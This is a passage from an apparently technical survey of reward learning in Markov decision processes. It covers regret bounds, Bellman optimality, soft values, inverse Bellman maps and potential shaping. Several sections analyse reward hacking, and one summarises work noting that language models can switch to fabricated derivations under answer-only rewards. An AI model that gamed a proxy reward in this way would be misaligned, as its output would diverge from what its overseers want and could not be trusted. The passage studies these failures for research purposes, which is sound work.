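because the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses the same factor to convert an error in estimated reward weights into an error in policy value.

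What usually matters is the loss from acting on R_hat. Let π* be optimal for R_true and π_hat optimal for R_hat. The regret of π_hat is J_R_true(π*) − J_R_true(π_hat), which one can split into three parts:

[J_R_true(π*) − J_R_hat(π*)] + [J_R_hat(π*) − J_R_hat(π_hat)] + [J_R_hat(π_hat) − J_R_true(π_hat)]

The first and last parts are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle part is at most 0, because no policy beats π_hat under R_hat. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the planner's policy is only within η of the best under R_hat, the bound rises by η.

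No bound smaller than 2ε/(1 − γ) holds in general. Suppose a process has one state and two actions, and the true reward for action A is 2ε higher per step than for action B. A learned reward that is ε too low for A and ε too high for B makes them look equal. The learner may then choose B forever and lose 2ε at every step, for a discounted total of 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5.

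The running example tolerates larger errors, since the terminal state has no error and both looping and finishing begin with "go". As long as no reward is off by more than 0.18, going and finishing remains the best plan under R_hat and the regret is zero. Slightly larger errors can make looping look best if the estimated rewards for "go" and "back" are too high and the one for "finish" is too low. The regret then jumps from 0 to 1.8, because it changes only when the preferred policy changes.

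Lazzati and Metelli use regret as the loss for planning, and they define it for every candidate reward because nobody knows which one determines the actual loss. For imitating a given policy, they instead use the absolute difference between that policy's value and the value of the learner's policy, so a learner that outperforms the policy it imitates also incurs a loss.

### Small errors on average

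Training a reward model makes its error small on average over the training data, which is much weaker than making it small everywhere. Suppose "back" accounts for one step in a thousand in the data, and R_hat gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0 but is otherwise perfect. The average error is 0.001. If every error were that small, the regret could not exceed 0.02. But an agent that loops forever takes "back" on 47% of its discounted steps, so looping is worth about 4.74 under R_hat, while going and finishing is worth only 1.8. An agent that optimises R_hat therefore loops, gets no reward under R_true and has a regret of 1.8.

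Overrated steps raise a policy's learned value. Because a planner picks the policy with the highest learned value, it tends to favour policies that take those steps often, so the problem is not only bad luck.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their account of reward hacking on this difference between the data and the new policy. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount in places the base policy seldom visits. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Earlier work on robust planning had assumed a uniform bound on the error, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some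 states.

A guarantee is still possible if the new policy stays close to the base policy. Let e be the error R_hat − R_true, and let p_π and p_base be the two occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1. The error in the estimated improvement over the base policy, per discounted step, is the sum of (p_π − p_base) · e over all states and actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most

√χ² · √(average of e² under the base policy), where χ² = Σ (p_π − p_base)² / p_base

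Training controls the second factor. The first, the χ² divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the data. If the base policy takes "back" on one step in a thousand, that step alone contributes about 223 to χ² for the looping policy, enough to make the guarantee useless.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty on this divergence guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The suitable penalty is smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. When developers train language models on human feedback, they usually penalise differences in action probabilities instead, but a small change in these probabilities can lead to very different states. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, optimising the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy.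 Penalising differences in occupancy prevented this, while the penalty on action probabilities was hard to tune in some environments.

### When two rewards rank policies differently

A reward puts all policies in order, from the lowest J to the highest. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy according to one reward could make it worse according to another. They call two rewards R1 and R2 hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

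J_R1(π) < J_R1(π′) and J_R2(π) > J_R2(π′)

If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Two rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if they are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the same order, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so cannot reverse the other's ranking.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room for certain or never cleans it, but hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9, and no other room, scores 0.9 on average under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic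 with probability 0.5 averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

The same thing happens in the running example if R_hat is correct except that "finish" gives 3 instead of 2. Both rewards rank going and finishing first, stopping second and looping last. An agent that always goes in s0 but finishes only 13% of the times it reaches s1 is worth 0.79 under R_true and 1.19 under R_hat. Stopping is worth 1 under both, so the agent is worse than stopping under R_true but better under R_hat.

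Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all stochastic policies in any finite process, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. (Their abstract mentions only the trivial case.) Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem.

To see why, suppose a weighted coin tossed before the run decides whether the agent goes and finishes or loops. Under R_true, this gamble is as good as stopping when the probability of finishing is about 0.56, since 0.56 × 1.8 is about 1. Under R_hat, the break-even probability is only 0.37. A gamble with a probability of 0.46 is therefore worse than stopping under R_true but better under R_hat. To rule out such disagreements, every policy must have the same break-even probability under both rewards,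 and then both rank all policies in the same order.

When an agent cannot choose between policies by a coin toss in advance, the argument has to be geometric. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visits to each state and action. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, those probabilities can be shifted slightly in any direction, and the points for the resulting policies fill a region with volume. Because J is linear in the visits, policies with equal value under R1 lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal value under R2. If the two surfaces through a point cross, the points in a wedge next to it are better under R1 and worse under R2. The region has volume, so some policy lies in the wedge and the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surfaces and improve in the same direction across them, and linearity extends this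 agreement from the small region to all policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem without relying on linearity. It shows that whenever two value functions are neither trivial nor equivalent, some small change to some policy raises one and lowers the other. The result therefore also covers errors in the transition probabilities.

Over a finite set of policies, a reward can be non-equivalent to R_true and still never contradict it. For example, if the agent can only stop, loop, or go and finish, setting "finish" to 1/0.9 makes stopping and finishing equally good. Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that such rewards always exist for finite sets, by changing a reward gradually into its negative and stopping at the first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two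 policies they always do, so two non-trivial rewards either agree or contradict each other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and proves that its learned reward is unhackable relative to them.

A uniform bound ε on the reward error limits the size of reversals but doesn't prevent them. If π beats π′ by more than δ under R_true, and π′ beats π by more than δ under R_hat, then the errors in the two policy values differ by more than 2δ. Each error is at most ε/(1 − γ), so δ must be less than ε/(1 − γ). Errors in the transition probabilities can allow larger reversals over long horizons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a simple bound that, for rewards between 0 and 1, allows reversals of up to 100 times the transition error at γ = 0.9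 and 10,000 times at γ = 0.99, compared with 10 and 100 times the reward error.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal of any size between any two policies, even policies that no training run would produce, so a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. For example, an agent that fully optimises the reward with 3 for "finish" still goes and finishes, and its regret under R_true is zero.

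## The optimal action-value function for a candidate reward

The optimal action-value function Q* gives the value of an action when every later choice is the best one available, so unlike the action values of a fixed policy, it doesn't depend on later mistakes. For a candidate reward R,

Q*_R(s, a) = max over π of Q_R^π(s, a)

As Chi and colleagues note, at least one deterministic policy attains this maximum for all states and actions at once. The optimal state value V*_R(s) is the largest Q*_R(s, a) in that state. Acting optimally from the next state onwards is therefore worth V*_R(s′), which gives the Bellman optimality equation:

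Q*_R(s, a) = Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q*_R(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, except that a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices. Q* appears on both sides, so this is a system of equations, one for each state and action. It isn't obvious that a solution exists or is unique.

### Existence and uniqueness

Let T_R be the operation that takes any table Q, with one number for each state-action pair, and computes the right-hand side of the equation from it. A table solves the equation if T_R leaves it unchanged.

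Suppose two tables Q1 and Q2 differ by at most D in every entry. Their maxima in any state also differ by at most D, because the best action in one table has a value at most D lower in the other. When we subtract T_R(Q2) from T_R(Q1), the rewards cancel, leaving γ times the average difference between the maxima over next states. T_R(Q1) and T_R(Q2) therefore differ by at most γD in every entry, and since γ < 1, T_R is a contraction.

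If Q1 and Q2 both solve the equation, T_R changes neither, so the largest difference D between them satisfies D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be 0, so there is at most one solution. Applying T_R repeatedly to any starting table converges to that solution. If the first application changes the entries by at most d, the next changes them by at most γd, then γ²d, and so on. These bounds have a finite sum, so the tables converge to a limit that T_R leaves unchanged. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem applied to T_R.

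The solution to the optimality equation is also the maximum action-value function over all policies. It satisfies the Bellman equation of any policy that picks an action with the largest value in each state, so it is that policy's action-value function. For any other policy, replacing the maximum with an average over the policy's choices never raises the right-hand side. Repeating this update from the solution never raises any entry in the table, and the table converges to the other policy's action values, so those values are no higher than the solution.

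The proof puts no condition on the reward, so Q* exists and is unique for every candidate. The proof does require measuring distance by the largest difference between entries. Rawat and Rust state the contraction property of the value function for Euclidean distance, but that version fails in the running example. Suppose one value function is 0 at every state and another differs only by assigning 1 to the terminal state. After one application of the Bellman equation, the two differ by 0.9 at all three states, so the Euclidean distance between them grows from 1 to about 1.56.

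### Value iteration on the example

Applying T_R repeatedly is called value iteration. Under the true reward, starting from zero, it gives:

| Round | s0, stop | s0, go | s1, finish | s1, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.62 |

After one round, the table contains only immediate rewards. In the second round, "go" becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and "back" becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 because stopping still has the highest value in s0. The third round corrects "back" to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. After k rounds, each entry is the best return available within k steps, so a fourth round changes nothing here, where no optimal route to the end takes more than three steps.

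In general, the error after k rounds is at most γ^k times the initial error. Chi and colleagues use this bound to show that (1/(1 − γ)) · log(initial error/ε) rounds are enough to reduce the error to ε. In the example, this formula gives 53 rounds for an error of 0.01, which is very conservative for such a short task.

Under the rival candidate, value iteration converges to 1 for "stop", 0.81 for "go", 0.5 for "finish" and 0.9 for "back". By comparison, "go" has a value of 0.45 under the policy that stops in s0 but would finish from s1. Q* for "go" is higher because the best choice in s1 is to take "back" and then stop in s0.

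A table can nearly satisfy the Bellman equation and still be far from Q*. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to a correct value function violates the equation by only (1 − γ)C. At γ = 0.99, values that are 1 too high everywhere violate it by 0.01. This error is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of actions, but errors that vary between states can.

Value iteration requires τ. A learner without it can use Q-learning, which adjusts one entry at a time from an observed transition and its reward. The maximum in each update tends to select entries that happen to be too high, and later updates spread the error. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors, and the bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly. Lee cautions that this is a difference between upper bounds, so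 individual runs may not show it. In reward learning, Q-learning has to use R_hat for the rewards, so this error is in addition to any error in R_hat.

### Without discounting

If γ = 1, the uniqueness argument yields only D ≤ D, which any D satisfies. The equation for the terminal state becomes Q = Q, so one has to set its value to 0 by definition. Loops cause a further problem. In the running example, the equations now require

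V*(s0) = max(1, V*(s1)) and V*(s1) = max(2, V*(s0))

Any common value c of at least 2 satisfies both. With c = 5, "go" and "back" each get 5, and an agent that picks the largest entry loops forever and receives no reward. The true optimum is c = 2, but "finish" and "back" then tie in s1, and an agent that always breaks the tie by choosing "back" also loops forever.

Fixing the number of steps solves this. Chi and colleagues index Q* by time step, set it to 0 after the last step, and compute it backwards. The values at each step are determined by those at the next, so there is exactly one solution. In the example, the values for stop, go, finish and back are 1, 0, 2 and 0 with one step left, and 1, 2, 2 and 1 with two steps left.

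If an episode is certain to end, it may not need a fixed length. In *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) learn Q* without discounting in processes with a terminal goal state. They call a deterministic policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Using a 1991 theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, they show that Q* is the unique solution if a proper policy exists and every improper policy has value −∞ from some state. The running example violates the second condition because looping is worth 0. If "go" and "back" each cost 0.1, looping is worth −∞ and the only solution is 1, 1.9, 2 and 1.8.

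The second condition involves the reward, so a learner that doesn't know the reward cannot check it. A candidate that rewards the agent for going back gives the loop an infinite value, so Q* is not finite. Requiring every policy to terminate is safer, because that condition depends only on τ and so covers every candidate. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) uses such a process to model the order in which to teach topics that build on one another. Each attempt has a cost and may fail, but every permitted policy eventually finishes at a finite expected cost, so the Bellman equation has a unique solution without further conditions.

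*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) says that assuming all policies are proper is often unrealistic. It also shows that discounted processes are a special case in which every policy is proper, because the discount can be replaced with an equivalent chance of ending the run at each step.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define Q* under the hidden reward by the undiscounted Bellman recursion. The recursion has no time-step index, so even within one finite episode it needs a condition such as certain termination to define a unique function.

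### Optimal advantages and optimal policies

The optimal advantage compares an action with the best one in the same state:

A*_R(s, a) = Q*_R(s, a) − V*_R(s)

Under the true reward, it is −0.8 for "stop", 0 for "go", 0 for "finish" and −0.38 for "back". An agent that goes back once from s1 and then acts optimally therefore loses 0.38 compared with finishing. (Lee defines the advantage with the opposite sign, so that it is never negative.)

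Lee proves that a deterministic policy is optimal from every state exactly when it chooses a greedy action, meaning one with zero advantage, in each state. If a policy chooses only greedy actions, V* satisfies the policy's Bellman equation, and since that equation has only one solution, V* is the policy's value. Conversely, an optimal policy has value V*, so by its Bellman equation each action it chooses has Q* equal to V*. The same argument covers randomised policies, because an average of the Q* values in a state can equal their maximum only if every action with positive probability attains it. The optimal policies are therefore all those that choose only greedy actions, with any probabilities, which can differ between states.

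Under the true reward, this means going in s0, finishing in s1 and taking any action in the terminal state. If "finish" is worth 1/0.9 instead of 2, stopping and going are both worth 1. The agent can then stop always, never or 30% of the time and still act optimally. Q* still has only one set of values, which are 1, 1, 1.11 and 0.9. It is unique even when the optimal policy is not, because it records the best achievable value and not how the agent achieves it.

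A policy can also achieve the highest J without being greedy in every state. Under the rival candidate, an agent that stops in s0 earns the maximum of 1, whatever it would do in s1. Its policy might be to finish in s1, which is worth 0.5, when going back is worth 0.9, but this doesn't lower J because the agent never reaches s1. Skalse and colleagues define optimal policies by J, so this policy counts as optimal under their definition, while Lee requires optimality in every state. The two definitions agree if the start distribution gives every state a positive probability.

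### Softening the maximum

Usually only one action is best in each state, as Rawat and Rust observe, so an optimal policy makes the same choice every time. Real people in the same state choose differently. Models of noisy behaviour therefore often replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

(1/β) · log Σ over a of exp(β · Q(s, a))

With n actions, this lies between the maximum and the maximum plus log(n)/β. Substituting it into the Bellman optimality equation defines the soft action-value function:

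Q^soft(s, a) = Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) · log Σ over a′ of exp(β · Q^soft(s′, a′))]

Raising every entry by D raises the log-sum-exp term by exactly D, and raising any entry never lowers it, so the contraction proof still works and the soft function is unique. It is never below Q* and exceeds it by at most γ log(n)/((1 − γ)β), or about 6.2/β in the running example. As β grows, it therefore converges to Q*. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, as Rawat and Rust do. Their scale parameter σ is 1/β here.)

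| State and action | Q* | Soft value, β = 10 | Soft value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s0, go | 1.8 | 1.802 | 2.74 |
| s1, finish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s1, back | 1.62 | 1.622 | 2.61 |

The Boltzmann-rational policy and the maximum causal entropy policy are both noisy and easy to confuse. The Boltzmann-rational policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β · A*). Using Q* instead of A* gives the same policy, because the two differ only by V*, which is the same for all actions in a state. The maximum causal entropy policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β · Q^soft), and maximises expected return plus 1/β times the entropy, or randomness, of its choice at each step.

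At β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational agent goes in s0 69% of the time and finishes in s1 59% of the time. The maximum causal entropy agent goes 85% of the time but finishes only 35% of the time. It gets an entropy bonus for every decision, so it prefers to stay in the task, as the agent did earlier when each step gave a constant bonus. The Boltzmann-rational agent assesses each action as if it would choose optimally afterwards, although its later choices are noisy too. At β = 10 the difference almost disappears, and both agents go back from s1 about 2% of the time.

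These figures assume that the terminal state has value 0, which follows if only one action is available there, as in Ho and colleagues' model. In Skalse and colleagues' model, all actions remain available in terminal states. Applied literally, the soft equation then adds the entropy bonus at every step after termination, for a total of 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.9. With the same reward and β, the maximum causal entropy agent then finishes in s1 with probability 70%. Anyone inferring a reward from such behaviour needs to know which convention applies.

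The entropy bonus also has more than one interpretation. According to Rawat and Rust, machine learning researchers treat it as a direct preference for randomising, while economists treat it as the expected value of random shocks to each option that the observer cannot see. If the shocks have an extreme value distribution, the observer sees the same choice probabilities as under the maximum causal entropy policy. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. They mention a third interpretation, by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options, though that model covers only one-off choices.

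### How Q* changes with the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies Q* by c. This fails for negative numbers. For example, if the true rewards change sign, the agent can avoid both losses by looping, and Q* becomes −1, 0, −2 and 0. With soft values, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by c, so larger rewards make a noisy agent more consistent.

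If two rewards differ by at most ε, their optimal action values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this standard result with the argument used for the contraction. Let D be the largest difference between the two Q* tables. The immediate rewards contribute at most ε to D and the discounted future at most γD, so D ≤ ε + γD.

*Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) gives a finer bound for each entry of Q*. The bound uses two totals, one for an optimal policy of each reward. Each total is the sum of the reward errors, weighted by the discounted visits that follow the action under that policy. The entry changes by at most the larger total. In the example, raising "finish" from 2 to 3 is an error of 1, for which the general bound is 10. The finer bounds are 0 for "stop", 0.9 for "go", 1 for "finish" and 0.81 for "back", which equal the actual changes.

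Optimal policies are less stable than Q*. When the reward for "finish" passes 1/0.9, Q* changes smoothly but the best action in s0 switches from stopping to going. Xu proves that any rule for selecting a deterministic optimal policy is discontinuous at a tie. The proof slightly raises the Q* entry of one tied action, then solves for the reward that produces the new table. That reward is close to the original one. If no reward is off by more than ε, the gap between two Q* entries changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The smallest gap under the true reward is 0.38, so errors below 0.019 cannot change the greedy action in either ordinary state.

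Xu uses this to explain some failures of language models. If a reward depends only on the final answer, a valid derivation and a fabricated one can earn the same reward, and a small change in the reward can switch the model from producing one to producing the other. Adding an entropy bonus makes the policy change continuously with the reward, but also makes the policy more random.

Q* is also a convex function of the reward. Each policy's action values are linear in the reward, and Q* is the maximum of these linear functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) writes optimal value in this form, as the largest inner product between the reward and a list of expected discounted visits. In the running example,

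V*(s0) = max{ R(stop), R(go) + 0.9 · R(finish), 5.26 · R(go) + 4.74 · R(back) }

The last term is the value of looping forever. A learner can compute the lists of visits once and reuse them for every candidate. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests that this may be more efficient when one process has many candidate rewards, and that the learner can leave out lists that are never strictly best. The saving depends on the process, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

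If only the reward x for "finish" is unknown, the optimal value of "go" is max(0.81, 0.9x), which is constant up to x = 0.9 and then rises linearly. The true reward and the rival candidate average to x = 1.25, which gives "go" an optimal value of 1.125. Averaging the optimal values for the two rewards gives a higher number, (1.8 + 0.81)/2 = 1.305, because each value assumes the best plan for its own reward. Averaging Q* over candidates therefore overestimates what a learner that cannot tell them apart can achieve.

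Optimal value is convex in the reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that it is sublinear, meaning that it scales with positive factors and that the optimal value of a sum of rewards is at most the sum of their optimal values. Sublinear functions are convex, but the paper concludes that optimal value is concave. Concavity holds when minimizing costs, because a minimum of linear functions is concave, as *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) proves.

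### As hidden as the reward

A learner that knows τ and γ can compute Q* for any candidate reward, but it cannot compute Q* for R_true without knowing R_true. In the running example, a learner that sees the agent choose "go" and then "finish" learns only that x is above about 1.11. For such x, the optimal advantage of "stop" is 1 − 0.9x and that of "back" is −0.19x. The demonstration therefore shows which actions have zero advantage, but not whether the others are slightly or much worse.

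Ho and colleagues' agent observes a reward after each action, but they stress that this immediate reward is not a noisy measurement of the action's long-term value, Q*. Each reward constrains only the difference between one entry of Q* and the expected best entry in the next state, so the agent has to combine many rewards to estimate Q*.

Q* is also no easier to learn than the average rewards R̄, because the full table of Q* values, together with τ and γ, determines R̄ through the Bellman optimality equation. When the process is known, Q* under the true reward is therefore exactly as hidden as the true reward, except that successor redistributions change the reward without changing Q*.

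## Recovering the reward from optimal action values

A learner that somehow had Q* for the hidden reward could work backwards to the reward. In the Bellman optimality equation, Q*(s, a) is the sum of the average reward R̄(s, a) and the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the second term leaves the first:

R̄(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

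This is the inverse Bellman map. In the running example, it gives back the true rewards:

| State and action | Q* | γ × best next Q* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s0, go | 1.8 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0 |
| s1, finish | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| s1, back | 1.62 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 0 |

Recovering the rewards from this table takes a single pass, whereas value iteration needed three rounds to compute the table from the rewards. The recovery requires τ and γ. With γ = 0.5, the same table gives rewards of 1, 0.8, 2 and 0.72.

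### Every table is the Q* of some reward

The map works on any table of numbers, even a made-up one. For example, if the values are 3 for "stop", 1 for "go", 0 for "finish" and 5 for "back", the map gives rewards of 3 for "stop", 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 for "go", 0 for "finish" and 5 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.3 for "back". Under these rewards, the optimal action values are 3, 1, 0 and 5.

This works for any table Q when γ is below 1. Let R_Q be the reward that the map computes from Q. Adding the discounted next value back to R_Q returns Q, so Q solves the Bellman optimality equation for R_Q. That equation has only one solution, so Q is the optimal action-value function of R_Q. No other reward on state-action pairs has the same optimal action-value function, because rearranging its Bellman equation would again give R_Q. For known τ and γ, every function of state and action is therefore the Q* of exactly one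 state-action reward. If terminal states must give no reward, the table has to be 0 there. Xu's proof about ties relied on this one-to-one correspondence.

Any table of action values is therefore consistent with some reward. The values can still rule out a reward that depends only on the state. With such a reward, the map would give the same number for every action in a state, but in s0 it gives 1 and 0.

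The map is also fairly stable. If every entry in an estimated table is off by at most ε, the recovered reward is off by at most (1 + γ)ε, because the subtracted term changes by at most γε. But rewards are often much smaller than values. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100. An error of 1 in the table is then only 1% of the largest possible value, but the recovered rewards can be off by as much as 1.99, which is more than their whole range. Planning with the recovered rewards doesn't remove the errors, because their Q* is the estimated table.

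The learner also needs to know whether its action values are optimal or belong to a fixed policy. For a fixed policy π, the map subtracts the value of π's next action instead of the value of the best one. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) writes this as R = (I − γP)Q, where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under π. The paper substitutes this expression for the reward when fitting a model to people's preferences, so it needs no separate representation of the reward. Because I − γP is invertible when γ is below 1, fixed-policy action values also correspond one-to-one with state-action rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this invertibility for bounded rewards in general.

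Suppose a policy stops in s0 and would finish in s1. Its action values under the true reward are 1, 1.8, 2 and 0.9. The fixed-policy map recovers a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for "back". A learner that wrongly treats these values as Q* gets 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.8 = −0.72.

For noisy agents, the subtracted term contains the soft maximum. *SequenceMatch* (2023) proves the one-to-one correspondence for a fixed policy with an entropy bonus, adapting a proof by Garg and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues use the same rearrangement for the soft action-value function. Here too, confusing the two maximums gives wrong rewards. For example, at β = 1 the soft value of "go" is 2.74, and treating the soft table as Q* gives "go" a reward of 0.39 instead of 0.

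Without discounting, some tables of action values are not the Q* of any reward. One example is 1, 5, 2, 5, which solves the undiscounted equations of the running example only because of the loop between s0 and s1. Text generation has no loops, because the state is the text so far and each action adds a token to it. For this case, *From r to Q* (2024) proves that rewards and optimal action-value functions correspond one-to-one, by working backwards from the finished texts. If two rewards differ, there is a state and action where they differ but after which they agree. The next state then has the same value under both rewards, so the optimal values of that action must differ.

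### Rewards on transitions

All of these results recover R̄, the reward averaged over next states. If the reward depends on the next state, many reward functions have the same average and therefore the same Q*. Skalse and colleagues prove that Q* determines R exactly up to successor redistribution, meaning changes to the reward that preserve this average.

Q* determines R̄ through the inverse Bellman map. R̄ also determines Q*, because the reward enters the Bellman optimality equation only through its average and the equation has one solution. Two rewards therefore have the same Q* exactly when they have the same R̄ for every state and action, which is the definition of a successor redistribution. By the same argument, the action values of a fixed policy and the soft action values leave the same ambiguity.

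Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 11 for the first state and −10 for the second, while another gives 0.5 for both. Each averages 0.5, so if the states have optimal values V1 and V2 and the discount factor is 0.9, the action is worth 0.5 + 0.45 · (V1 + V2) under either reward function. Q* is therefore the same for a person who badly wants the first outcome and dreads the second as for a person who doesn't care which one happens.

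A learner also cannot distinguish the two rewards using anything computed from Q*, such as the optimal policies or the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent. It could distinguish them by observing the reward once after the step, or if the transition probabilities changed.

In the running example, Q* fixes the 6 averages in R̄ and leaves 12 of the reward's 18 dimensions undetermined. Those 12 are the rewards for steps that cannot happen. In a process with more randomness, Q* does not fully determine the rewards for some steps that the agent takes.

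If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, so the optimal action values determine it uniquely. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reward depends only on the state, even the state values of a single known policy are enough to identify it, since R(s) equals V^π(s) minus γ times the expected V^π at the next state.

### Potential shaping

The optimal advantage A* gives how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. Q* also gives the value of that best action, which is one extra number per state. Potential shaping is the change to a reward that alters these values but keeps the differences between actions in each state the same.

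Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a safe way for designers to add hints to a reward. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state, such as a measure of closeness to a goal, with Φ = 0 at terminal states. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers Q* by Φ(s) for every action in s. To prove this, put the table Q*_R(s, a) − Φ(s) into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation for R′:

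Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q*_R(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Φ(s′) doesn't depend on a′, so it comes out of the maximum as −γΦ(s′) and cancels the +γΦ(s′). This leaves the right-hand side for R minus Φ(s), which equals Q*_R(s, a) − Φ(s). The table therefore solves the equation for R′, and since the solution is unique, it is Q*_R′. Subtracting Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the greedy actions don't change.

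In the running example, let Φ(s1) = 0.5 and Φ(s0) = 0:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q*, true | Q*, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s0, go | 0 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| s1, finish | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| s1, back | 0 | −0.5 | 1.62 | 1.12 |

Entering s1 now earns 0.45. Leaving it loses 0.5 one step later, which is worth 0.45 after discounting, so going back and forth gains nothing. If a designer gave the 0.45 bonus but left out the penalty for leaving, looping forever would return about 2.37, more than the 2.25 from going to s1 and then finishing. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping "bugs" to added rewards that don't come from a potential.

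The same cancellation happens along every trajectory. Over n steps, shaping changes the return by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. For an infinite trajectory with γ below 1, the first term vanishes and the return falls by Φ(s_0), whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best ones. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) develops the analogy with physics, in which the added reward is the gradient of a potential.

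Shaping also explains what went wrong when the running example had an extra 1 per step before termination. A potential of −10 in s0 and s1 adds 1 to the reward for "go" and "back" but 10 to the reward for "stop" and "finish". The extra 10 makes up for the endless 1s that the agent gives up by terminating, so its behavior doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the process. The course notes *Reward Shaping* note that the converse needs an assumption about the transition probabilities, and *Calculus on MDPs* later weakened that assumption.

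Adding 1 to "finish" preserves the optimal policy only for some rewards. It does so when it raises "finish" from 2 to 3, but under the rival candidate it raises "finish" from 0.5 to 1.5 and switches the best first action from stopping to going. Shaping preserves the optimal policy under both candidates, so a designer who doesn't know the reward can safely add shaping, but not 1 to "finish".

### From action values to advantages

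Shaping subtracts the same number from Q* and V*, so it leaves A* unchanged. Successor redistribution doesn't change Q*, so it doesn't change A* either. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only changes to the reward that preserve A*.

Suppose R1 and R2 have the same optimal advantage. Shape R1 with the potential Φ(s) = V*_R1(s) − V*_R2(s), which is 0 at terminal states as required. The new optimal action values are

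Q*_R1 − V*_R1 + V*_R2 = A*_R1 + V*_R2 = A*_R2 + V*_R2 = Q*_R2

The shaped version of R1 has the same Q* as R2, so the two can differ only by a successor redistribution.

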